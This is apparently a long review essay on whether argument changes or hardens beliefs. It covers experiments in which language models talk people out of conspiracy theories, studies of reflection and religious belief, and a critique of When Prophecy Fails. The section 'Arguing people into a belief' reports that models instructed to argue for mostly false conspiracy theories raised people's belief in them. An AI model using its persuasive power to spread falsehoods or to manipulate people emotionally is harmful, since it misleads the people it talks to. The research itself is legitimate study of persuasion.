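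### Which part of the conversation persuades people

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also ran an experiment with 1,290 people (*Just the Facts*) in which they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows the average fall in belief for some versions.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
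| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the original, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than six or seven points. Without evidence, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of September 11. Haushofer and Reisinger suspected that religious belief is more vulnerable to emotional appeals than to scientific ones, but the reverse seems true of belief in conspiracy theories.

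People might have admitted that their evidence was bad but kept the theory, as we would expect from Popper's immunizing stratagems. The researchers therefore had some participants rate a statement of the theory that left out their evidence. Belief in that statement fell by 13.3 points, so participants had become less confident in the theory as well as in the evidence.

The back-and-forth mattered less than one might expect. In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's own reasons, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58 to 101 percent.

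Conversation had a clearer advantage in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which reports experiments on political opinions with 76,977 British adults. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message from one. Giving the model information about the person, such as her age, her politics or her reasons for her opinion, added only 0.4 points to an effect of about 8.5. This may understate the value of answering someone's own reasons, because people whose model had no such information could still bring up their reasons themselves.

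The second experiment in *Just the Facts* is also relevant to Alexander's idea that bad arguments inoculate people against good ones. Participants who said they had heard many arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as those who had heard few. But those who thought the arguments they had heard were weak changed their views less. Weak arguments may have made these people more resistant, or people who are harder to persuade may judge more arguments to be weak.

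### Beliefs with more at stake

Few people's friendships or self-respect depend on their beliefs about who shot Kennedy. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tested beliefs more closely tied to prejudice and identity. The team recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some argued with a language model about their belief, some talked to it about working from home, and others only read that researchers had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

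The argument lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about work, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. The warning alone therefore seems to have lowered belief by about four points. The warning is close to criticism that condemns a belief without giving reasons, and even it did not harden belief on average. The argument worked less well on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall.

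About a month later, 896 of the participants answered again. The average rating among those who had argued with the model had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and was now 70.3, so about 80 percent of the fall remained. The control group's ratings had also fallen, as regression to the mean predicts, so the researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained. Hackenburg and his co-authors found that 36 to 42 percent of the change in political opinions remained after a month. The unusually durable effect in the first conspiracy experiment may therefore not extend to other beliefs.

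Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also studied beliefs that most experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Belief fell by 5 points among the 449 people who held these, compared with 10 points among 506 believers in conspiracies. The study had no control group that talked about something else, and in the original experiments belief fell by one to two points in such groups. More than 40 percent of participants also dropped out, and people who disliked the conversation may have been the most likely to leave.

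Boissin and her co-authors told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, which many took to mean a human. The description made no difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues did find a difference in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories with 554 British and American adults who disliked the vaccine. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people thought the critic was an AI and by 13.8 when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which would have exaggerated the difference if these people were also harder to persuade.

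Participants in that experiment considered the supposed humans more neutral than the AI, which may be why they found them more persuasive. Similarly, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had reason to think a model was politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise. A Christian might react the same way to a critic she knows is an atheist.

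### Arguing people into a belief

If people give up false beliefs because they recognise good evidence, it should be harder for a model to persuade them of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false.

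In the first experiment, average belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points after arguments for the theory and fell by 12.1 after arguments against it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, arguments for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguments against one lowered it by 11.0. The true position was therefore more persuasive only when the model was restricted to accurate claims. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

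This supports part of Alexander's case for ignoring clever arguments. If a person moves about 12 points towards whichever side she hears, she can learn little about who is right from being persuaded. The experiments also suggest that a skilled preacher could strengthen a wavering Christian's faith about as easily as an atheist could weaken it. But this is not hardening, because the beliefs that grew stronger were the ones people had heard arguments for.

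### People who did not move

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a small study for a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, had a less encouraging result for critics. Conway recruited Trump supporters who thought that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Fifteen of them discussed this with a chatbot that was supposed to challenge them, and ten others discussed which genre of music is best. Confidence in the belief averaged 81.7 before the conversation and 81.9 afterwards. Most people's answers hardly changed, but one person's confidence fell by 40 points and another's rose by 20.

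By contrast, in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's original experiments, belief in election fraud fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group. The two results may not conflict, because the Maryland study's margin of error is about eight points either way, with only 15 people whose answers changed by such different amounts. A typical fall of seven points is therefore still possible.

The chatbots also behaved differently. Several of Conway's participants complained that their chatbot asked questions and offered no facts. One said the chatbot's counterarguments had, if anything, further supported the idea that there was fraud. The conversations these participants describe resemble the version in *Just the Facts* in which the chatbot avoided evidence and lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

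Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that researchers who compare ratings before and after a conversation pay too little attention to the people who resist. They studied transcripts from the original experiments and found participants who dismissed the model as naive or lost their temper with it. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." They warn that the conversation may have reinforced such people's beliefs. However, they offer no measurements of this, and anger at a critic is weak evidence that a belief has hardened.

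They also object that the model writes something different to every participant, so nobody can say exactly what the treatment was. Random assignment still shows that the conversations as a whole lowered belief. But it is harder to say which arguments did so, or whether they would work outside the English-speaking countries where researchers have run almost all of these studies.

The published figures give only a rough idea of how many individuals hardened. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, excluding the version without evidence, 1,058 people explained their final rating, and 474 of them (45 percent) had a rating that was the same as before or higher. The researchers counted these two outcomes together, so the share whose rating rose must be lower than 45 percent, and some ratings would have risen even without an argument. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, changes in belief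 varied much more among people who knowingly argued with an AI (standard deviation 16.7 points) than in the control group (5.8 points). This wider spread is only partial evidence that a few people hardened.

### What would differ for religion

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind on religious belief itself. In a related study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), researchers posed to language models as lifelong members of one religion who now felt drawn to another, and scored how far the replies encouraged or discouraged the change. They did not measure how such advice affects believers.

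The conspiracy experiments include many religious people. In both *Just the Facts* and the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, more religious participants changed their minds about conspiracy theories roughly as much as less religious ones. So religious people are not unusually closed to argument in general, though they may treat their religion differently from other subjects.

Having friends and relatives who share a belief did not protect it completely either. In *Just the Facts*, the quarter of participants with the most support for their belief from people close to them still moved 7.3 points more than the control group. But a Jehovah's Witness who stops believing may lose her whole family, while someone who changes their mind about Area 51 is unlikely to lose a friend over it.

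A critic of religion would also have fewer facts to use, as with printed corrections. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, nearly half of the models' claims were specific and checkable, for example that a horizontal rod held out the flag on the moon. A model arguing about whether a good God would allow suffering would have to rely mainly on reasoning. The experiments can't show how well reasoning works alone, because the version without evidence also left out reasoned argument.

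The effect might also fade faster, since churchgoers hear their religion defended far more often than most people hear a theory about Kennedy defended. To check, researchers would need to ask participants about their beliefs again after they had discussed the conversation with their pastors and families.

This research also raises an ethical question, and Wardle and her co-authors want an independent board to consider which beliefs researchers should try to change at all. Many people who would approve of researchers talking someone out of antisemitism would object to their talking someone out of Islam.

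### Deep canvassing

Campaigners in the United States have developed deep canvassing, a kind of conversation that relies much less on facts. A volunteer at the door asks a voter what she thinks, listens without judging her, and exchanges personal stories with her. The method first became famous through a 2014 study of attitudes to same-sex marriage. The journal *Science* retracted the study after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found signs that its data were not genuine.

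Broockman and Kalla then ran a real trial in South Florida, which they published in 2016. Canvassers talked with 501 voters for about ten minutes each, with some about transgender people and with others about recycling. Those who had talked about transgender people became less prejudiced against them, and the difference lasted at least three months.

In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 6,869 voters. In one of them, about unauthorized immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect. Canvassers who also exchanged stories with voters, without judging them, made voters' attitudes less hostile for at least four months, though only by 0.08 standard deviations.

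This seems to contradict the finding that language models persuade people mainly with evidence. But the canvassers were trying to change how voters felt about a group of people, and a voter can accept every fact about immigration and still resent immigrants. A volunteer also can't recall as many relevant facts as a language model. The effect sizes are very different, but they are hard to compare because the canvassing researchers measured attitudes in surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. People who argued with a model rated the same sentence again minutes later, when they could easily guess what the researchers hoped for.

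Deep canvassing was one of eight strategies that Hackenburg and his co-authors told their models to use, and it worked less well than the instruction to provide facts and evidence. This was a poor test of the method because a language model has no life story to share. The door-to-door trials suggest that a friendly atheist might improve a believer's opinion of atheists, but they give little reason to expect the believer to become less sure that God exists.

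### Street epistemology

Street epistemology is a way of questioning believers about how they know their beliefs are true. The philosopher Peter Boghossian described it in *A Manual for Creating Atheists* (2013), and enthusiasts have since posted many of their conversations online. The questioner asks a believer what she believes, how confident she is and what her main reason is. He then asks whether that kind of reason is reliable, without arguing against the doctrine itself.

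Suppose a believer is 90 percent confident in Christianity, mainly because she feels God's presence when she prays. A critic might ask whether Hindus have similar feelings about their gods, and how an outsider could tell who was right. If she decides she would be just as likely to have the feeling even if Christianity were false, Bayes' rule implies that the feeling is no evidence for it. Her confidence should then drop to whatever her other reasons justify. But she may remember those reasons more clearly when asked about them, or decide that Hindus are feeling the presence of the same God.

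There seems to be no published randomized trial of the method, so the evidence is mostly recordings and practitioners' own reports. Practitioners can choose which conversations to post, and people who are willing to stop and discuss their faith with a stranger may be unusually open-minded. A believer who gives a lower number at the end may be trying to be polite to the person who has just questioned her.

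The closest experiments offer little encouragement to a critic who relies on questions. Conway's chatbot mostly asked questions, and few people changed their minds. In *Just the Facts*, models that did more to build rapport, which often went with asking questions, were no more persuasive. However, both studies concerned conspiracy theories, where a critic who only asks questions gives up the chance to present facts. A critic discussing a Christian's experience of prayer has fewer facts to present, and so gives up less by only asking questions.

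## Reflection, reasoning skill and firmness of belief

Street epistemologists hope that a few questions will lead a believer to examine her reasons. Psychologists have tried to prompt the same reflection without such questions. They have asked people how strongly they believe in God after showing them pictures meant to make them thoughtful, or telling them to wait before answering.

One theory is that belief in God rests partly on quick intuitions, such as the sense that things exist for a purpose or that a mind could outlive its body. Slower thinking can override an intuition, as in a well-known puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. If belief in God comes from intuition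 in the way the 10-cent answer does, reflection should weaken it.

### Pictures, scrambled words and awkward fonts

*Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief* (Gervais and Norenzayan, 2012) reported four experiments that seemed to confirm this. In the first, Canadian students looked at pictures of either Rodin's statue *The Thinker* or an ancient Greek discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. In the next two, people unscrambled sentences that did or did not contain words such as "reason" and "ponder". In the last, they answered questions about religion printed in either an ordinary font or one that was hard to read. Earlier researchers had found that hard-to-read fonts made people think more carefully.

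| Prompt to reflect | People | Scale | Belief without prompt | Belief with prompt | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of *The Thinker* | 57 | 0–100 | 61.6 | 41.4 | −0.59 |
| Scrambled words, students | 93 | 3–21 | 12.7 | 10.1 | −0.44 |
| Scrambled words, American adults | 145 | 10–70 | 40.2 | 34.4 | −0.36 |
| Hard-to-read font | 179 | 3–21 | 12.2 | 10.4 | −0.31 |

Participants rarely guessed that the prompts were related to the questions about religion, so a demand effect is unlikely. But each difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03 or 0.04). Even if the true effects were as large as those in the table, each experiment would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching significance, and all four would have done so about one time in ten. Sanchez and colleagues mention that another team had flagged the paper for this kind of improbable success,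 though statisticians disagree about how much such a test can show about a single paper.

Amitai Shenhav, David Rand and Joshua Greene found something similar with a writing exercise. According to Medical Xpress (2011), people who wrote about a time when intuition had served them well were more likely to say they were convinced of God's existence than people who wrote about a success they owed to reflection. Researchers in Turkey later repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found no effect on belief. Their participants said they relied more on intuition after writing in its favour, but their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not change. They may just have said what the exercise seemed to call for.

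The experiment with *The Thinker* did not replicate either. Sanchez and his co-authors repeated it at three colleges and online. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated it with 531 people as one of 21 experiments from those journals. Both teams used the original materials, and in both replications the people who had looked at *The Thinker* reported very slightly more belief in God than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

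The prompts may not make anyone reflect, so these failures don't show that reflection leaves belief unchanged. Sanchez and his colleagues list larger studies that used the Cognitive Reflection Test to check whether the prompts work. Scores did not improve among 247 people shown pictures of *The Thinker*, 846 people given scrambled words, or 7,367 people given text in a hard-to-read font.

One result did look like hardening. At a Lutheran university, where belief was already highest, students who saw *The Thinker* averaged 87.4, compared with 76.9 for those who saw the discus thrower. Sanchez and his colleagues therefore considered whether thinking reinforces existing beliefs, making moderate believers less sure and strong believers surer. They found little support for this. The differences among the four sites were no larger than chance would allow, and even if the prompt does nothing, there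 is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of four sites will show a significant difference. Gervais and Norenzayan had also measured belief in advance in two of their experiments, and strong believers had not reacted differently from others.

### Twenty seconds of thought

A more direct way to make people reflect is to give them time. Yilmaz and Isler (2019), in *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers*, asked 999 Americans how strongly they believed in God, on a scale from 0 to 100. They told a third to answer within five seconds, told another third to think for 20 seconds first, and let the rest take as long as they liked. They paid a bonus to those who followed the time instructions. People who had to hurry were more likely to say afterwards that they had relied on intuition.

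Yilmaz and Isler expected the people who reflected to believe less, but the three groups' belief scores were almost identical, averaging 61.0 when rushed, 61.4 after a delay and 60.6 with no time limit. They then looked at atheists and agnostics separately and found averages of 8.7 when rushed and 15.1 after a delay. Believers showed no significant difference.

They newly predicted that reflection would raise belief in God, especially among non-believers, and tested this on 603 other people. This time everyone answered twice, first within five seconds and then after a prompt to reflect for 20 seconds, when they could keep or revise their first answer. Average belief rose from 3.55 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, a tiny but statistically significant increase (p = 0.009). The table shows who changed their answers.

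| First answer: God or gods… | People | Moved towards disbelief | No change | Moved towards belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely do not exist | 89 | – | 64 | 25 |
| Probably do not exist | 92 | 1 | 66 | 25 |
| Not sure | 60 | 9 | 36 | 15 |
| Probably exist | 121 | 20 | 84 | 17 |
| Definitely exist | 241 | 20 | 221 | – |

Most of the rise in average belief came from people who had first said that God probably or definitely doesn't exist, and nearly all of those who revised that answer moved towards "not sure". The higher average therefore doesn't mean that thinking about God strengthens faith. If reflection moves an atheist's rating from 9 to 15 out of 100, it has raised her belief in God but weakened her conviction. Her view would have hardened if her rating had fallen from 9 towards zero.

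Very few people in the experiment hardened in this sense. Of those who first said "probably", 17 moved to "definitely exist" and one to "definitely do not exist". By contrast, 87 people moved from one side or the other towards the middle. Those who started on the believing side became, on average, slightly less sure.

Even this shift towards doubt may be partly an artefact. Someone who hurriedly picks an end of the scale can only move her answer towards the middle, and regression to the mean would have a similar effect. Yilmaz and Isler would have needed a group that answered quickly twice to rule this out. Their first experiment avoids the problem because they assigned people to the three conditions at random. Non-believers who had time to think did give higher ratings in that experiment, but Yilmaz and Isler made that comparison only after seeing the overall result, and a few unusually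 high ratings could have produced much of the difference.

The researchers expected any effect to be small. Most adults have been asked about God many times and know what they think, so another 20 seconds of thought is unlikely to raise a consideration that is new to them. Such brief reflection is very different from spending months wondering whether one's religion is true.

### Skill as a weapon

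People who reason well have had years to apply that skill to their beliefs, and might have found more flaws in them than other people have, or more ways to defend them. The best-known evidence that reasoning skill helps people defend their beliefs comes from politics. In an experiment published in 2017, Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic measured the numeracy (skill with numbers) of 1,111 Americans and gave them the results of an invented trial of a skin cream.

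| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream. About 75 percent of those who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. At a glance, though, the cream seems to work, because 223 is the largest number in the table. As expected, numerate people were more likely to read the table correctly.

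Other participants saw the same numbers relabelled as data on whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The correct answer favoured gun control in some versions and counted against it in others. Less numerate people were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among the more numerate, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, accepting a first impression when it suits them and doing the arithmetic when it doesn't.

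If religious people do the same, a believer who is good at logic would be harder to persuade than one who isn't. But the participants only had to say what a table showed, and Kahan and his colleagues did not measure whether anyone's view of gun control changed. Their result is therefore evidence of selective scrutiny but not of hardening.

Attempts to replicate the numeracy finding have had mixed results at best. In 2020 Paul Connor and colleagues adapted the experiment for 746 Western Europeans, using figures about immigration. Participants again tended to read the figures in line with their outlook, but the more numerate were no more divided than the rest. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

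Tappin and Rand, with Gordon Pennycook, have also questioned what such experiments can show. Liberals and conservatives want different things to be true about guns, but they also expect different things to be true, and either could affect how they read a table. Suppose a conservative thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a study of handgun bans will find that they increase crime. Her quick calculation suggests that this study found the opposite, but she gets such puzzles right only 75 percent of the time. The odds that the study really found a fall in crime are then

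(0.2 × 0.75) : (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.15 : 0.20,

or about 43 percent, so she should suspect a mistake and answer that crime rose. A liberal who expected a fall, and whose calculation is just as unreliable, should be 92 percent sure that the study found one. They give opposite answers even if neither of them cares how the study came out.

This explanation works less well for numerate people. If the conservative's calculations were right 95 percent of the time, she should be 83 percent sure that crime fell and should answer correctly, so the gap between her and the liberal ought to shrink as numeracy rises. To explain the larger gap that Kahan found, we would also have to assume that numerate people calculate mainly when their first impression surprises them. That assumption is plausible and doesn't require any wish to protect a belief. A theologian who checks an atheist's argument more carefully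 than a fellow believer's might likewise be protecting her faith or be surprised by the conclusion.

### Who believes in God, in 19 countries

Good reasoners are, on average, slightly less religious than other people. *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, a 2016 paper by Pennycook and others, reviewed 35 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found only two notable exceptions to this pattern. If reasoning skill mainly helped people defend the religion they grew up with, good reasoners should be at least as religious as everyone else.

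Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, analysed answers from 7,771 university students who had tried three puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. Belief in God was about 3.8 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 for each puzzle a student solved, so students who solved all three would average about 11 or 12 points below those who solved none. The correlation was −0.13, meaning that puzzle scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in belief. The evidence for this pattern was clear in most countries but too uncertain to support a conclusion in Hungary and Spain.

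Three earlier international surveys also found a weak negative link overall, but their results conflicted on where it holds. In one, with 13 countries, more reflective people in Britain were more likely to believe in God. In another, with 16, there was no evidence of a link in Nigeria, Egypt or Saudi Arabia. In the third, with eight, the link seemed to be positive in India, though both other surveys had found the usual pattern there. Ghasemi and his co-authors think some of these contradictions may have arisen because the earlier researchers recruited different kinds of people in different countries. Ghasemi's team used only students, which makes the countries easier to compare but the results less informative about everyone else.

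The puzzles might themselves make people doubt. Finley, Tang and Schmeichel (2015), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Individual Differences in Analytic Thinking and Religious Belief*, found that good reasoners were significantly less religious only when the puzzles came before the questions about religion. When Ghasemi and his colleagues randomized the order, belief averaged 50.4 after the puzzles and 51.6 before them, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2016 paper also found the link when people answered the puzzles and the religion questions in separate surveys.

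These averages are a poor measure of how firmly anyone believes. Suppose half of weak reasoners are believers who rate God's existence at 90 and half are unbelievers who rate it at 10, for an average of 50. Suppose also that 42 percent of strong reasoners are believers at 95 and 58 percent are unbelievers at 5. Their average is about 43, which looks like the usual link between reasoning and doubt, but every believer among the strong reasoners is surer than every believer among the weak ones. Researchers could check for this by looking at believers and unbelievers separately. The possibility is worth taking seriously because belief in God tends to cluster at the two ends of the scale, as Sanchez and his colleagues found in their data.

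Goetz predicted that a believer who reasons well would stay as sure as before and start obeying more of her religion's rules. A question about God's existence would not measure that change either.

The surveys also don't show that reasoning causes disbelief, since upbringing could explain the link. Yilmaz and Isler suggest that people who trust their intuitions may also find religion more appealing in the first place. In both rounds of their second experiment, people with higher puzzle scores tended to believe less, as in earlier research, but they were no more likely than others to change their answer after reflecting.

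Even if reasoning does cause disbelief, Yudkowsky's imagined course would have only a small effect. Sanchez and his colleagues cite a correlation of −0.18 from the 2016 review. Improving students' reasoning by half a standard deviation would be a considerable achievement. If the whole correlation came from reasoning weakening belief, that improvement would lower their belief in God by about 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size without measuring belief beforehand, researchers would need more than 1,900 students in each group.

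### How philosophers judge arguments about God

Philosophers are highly trained in argument, but those who specialise in religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt asked philosophers to rate eight arguments for God's existence and eight against it. Theists gave higher ratings to the arguments for God, and atheists to the arguments against.

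Either bias or good reasoning could explain this. A philosopher who finds the argument from evil strong has a reason to become an atheist, and may have stopped believing because of it. Another may have been an atheist since childhood and rate the argument highly because she likes its conclusion. Both would give the same answers on the questionnaire. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) therefore describes such findings as correlations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know what each philosopher believed before she first encountered the argument, for example by following students through a philosophy degree.

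Another problem with the ratings, Tobia points out, is that the philosophers in a survey De Cruz had reported earlier saw only the name of each argument, such as "the argument from beauty". A theist who has read widely in defence of theism may think of the best version of that argument, while an atheist remembers a poor one. Both could then be right about the version each had in mind.

Tobia therefore gave 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology two complete arguments that were nearly identical but reached opposite conclusions. Both concerned a being that exists necessarily and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, and both assumed that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The first added the premise that such a being is possible, and concluded that it exists. The second added the premise that there possibly is no such being, and concluded that there is none.

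Participants rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 10. Theists rated the argument for God 2.4 points higher than its counterpart, agnostics 0.4 points higher, and atheists 1.2 points lower. Specialists in the philosophy of religion showed no sign of being less affected than other philosophers.

This need not be bias, even though the arguments have nearly the same form. A being that exists necessarily would exist in every possible situation, so if it is possible, it is actual. Anyone who accepts the shared assumption should therefore be as confident in each premise as in its conclusion. A theologian who is 90 percent sure that this being exists should give the first premise 90 percent and the second 10 percent, and an atheist who is 90 percent sure that it doesn't should do the reverse. If "strong" means likely to establish its conclusion, they should disagree about which argument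 is stronger, and an agnostic should see little difference.

Tobia has some sympathy for this defence but thinks it concedes too much. Philosophers usually claim to assess an argument on its own merits, and someone who accepts a moral theory for one reason should still be able to recognise a bad argument for it. If philosophers' ratings of arguments depend on their other beliefs about God, they should not present those ratings as independent evidence.

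He also asked whether each conclusion followed logically from its premises. A person's confidence in God should not affect the answer, because an argument can be valid even if its premises are false. Among theists, 88 percent called the argument for God valid, but only 65 percent, still a majority, said the same of the argument against. This gap is better evidence of bias than the ratings of strength. However, the argument against God takes an extra step or two to verify, because the shared assumption applies to it only indirectly, so some theists may have found it harder for reasons unrelated to their faith. Comparison with atheists and agnostics could have shown whether that was so, but there were only about ten of each, so a single person's answer would change a group's result by about ten percentage points.

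## Religious groups whose prophecies failed

Most people in these studies risked little by changing a questionnaire answer. The idea that refutation hardens belief became famous because of a small group near Chicago whose members had prepared to leave Earth.

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife, thought that beings from outer space were guiding her hand to write messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former Christian missionaries. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

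The three psychologists expected a failed prediction to strengthen belief under five conditions. Believers must hold the belief deeply and act on it, and they must have made commitments that are hard to reverse. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and believers must recognise that it has failed. They must also have other believers around them. The psychologists thought such people can't easily admit they were wrong, so they reassure themselves by winning converts.

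*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported just that. According to the book, Martin's group made one short attempt at publicity in August and September 1954, then mostly avoided outsiders. On the night of 20 December, the believers waited for a saucer that never came. Early the next morning, Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The members had been turning most reporters away, but now they contacted the press. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the faith of Martin and the Laugheads remained "firm, unshaken and lasting". They implied that a similar disappointment after the crucifixion could explain why the first Christians were so eager to spread their religion.

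Even if all this were accurate, it would be weak evidence of hardening. The psychologists inferred conviction largely from how eagerly people recruited, but someone may call a newspaper because she is tired of being mocked in the press. The psychologists also studied only one group, without a comparison group.

### Recruiting before the flood

Thomas Kelly, a political scientist by training (not the philosopher Kelly who wrote about dogmatism), compared *When Prophecy Fails* with flying-saucer magazines from the 1950s and Festinger's newly unsealed papers at the University of Michigan. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

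Kelly found that the group had done a good deal of recruiting before the prophecy failed, so it could not have started recruiting in response to the failure. In messages that Martin wrote down in April and May 1954, the space beings told her to look for followers and "spread the news". Charles Laughead sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none of them printed it. But the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, with an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and printed a sequel in October. The researchers' own notes record Martin complaining that the police were watching her because of her work with high school students.

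Kelly also shows that the book treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a salesman of cemetery plots called at Martin's house, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to him. The book places this visit in a period when the group supposedly did little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured a visiting air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of how the group won converts.

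The dates weaken some of Kelly's evidence, though. Kelly quotes Riecken's remark that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and a note about Martin handing visitors over to "lieutenants", but these documents date from 18 and 19 December. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Festinger and his colleagues could count recruiting at that point as a response to disappointment. The magazine articles and the spring messages are earlier, and they are enough to show that the group was trying to spread its beliefs months before any prediction had failed.

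The members' attitude to reporters did change after the flood failed to arrive. Kelly suggests that beforehand they had been too busy practising a password and removing all the metal from their clothes, and that afterwards they wanted to give their side of a story that newspapers were mocking. J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of American religion, had argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that their dealings with the press continued earlier attempts to get its attention. The burst of activity was short, and an observer who first visited on Christmas Day reported no sign of a recruitment process.

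### Brother Henry

The psychologists also helped cause the events they described. Martin took Riecken for a spiritual authority, called him Brother Henry and told him he was God's favourite son. Riecken wrote in early December that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had had a message to give it.

When the saucers failed to come, Riecken pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed and mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it. He then walked out. Charles Laughead followed, and Riecken told him he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech about how much he had given up, and said "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. She then revealed a message that God had called off the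 flood.

Laughead's speech is still some of the best evidence for the dissonance explanation, because he gave his own losses as a reason to go on believing. But he was also trying to comfort a man he thought was important, who had just begged him for reassurance. He refused to give up his belief, though nothing in the speech suggests that he was surer of it than he had been the day before.

Other observers interfered too. Liz Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who rescued her from a flood, and Martin accepted her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams also faked messages from space for another member. As an example of lasting belief, the book describes a follower who would not break the seal on a box of Martin's prophecies to get his own papers out. According to the notes, Riecken had put a "Seal of Protection" on the box himself and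 given the box to one of the paid observers. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, an article about Kelly's research, reports that the psychologists and their observers made up about a third of the group.

### Whether Martin gave up her belief

In 1955 Martin told the editor of the *Saucerian*, another flying-saucer magazine, that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Within two years, Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes, which contain no defense of the prediction or the message about the cancelled flood.

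Kelly describes this as recanting, which fits Martin's remark to the newspaper better than the one to the editor. Martin had told people to rush into her back garden to meet a spaceship. By saying that she had never expected a physical one, she was reinterpreting the prediction, much as the Jehovah's Witnesses had done with 1914. The Debrief also describes her change of mind as more nuanced than an admission of error. She still believed that she was in contact with beings from space, as did the Laugheads, and Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted.

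Whether belief survived therefore depends partly on which belief we mean. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was "a bit narrow", and that he should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly argues that Festinger and his colleagues had set a stricter standard. When they discussed the Millerites, American Christians who had expected Jesus to return in 1844, they suggested that his absence refuted the sect's own belief, not Christianity. By the same reasoning, the belief at issue in 1954 was Martin's prophecy and her explanation of its failure.

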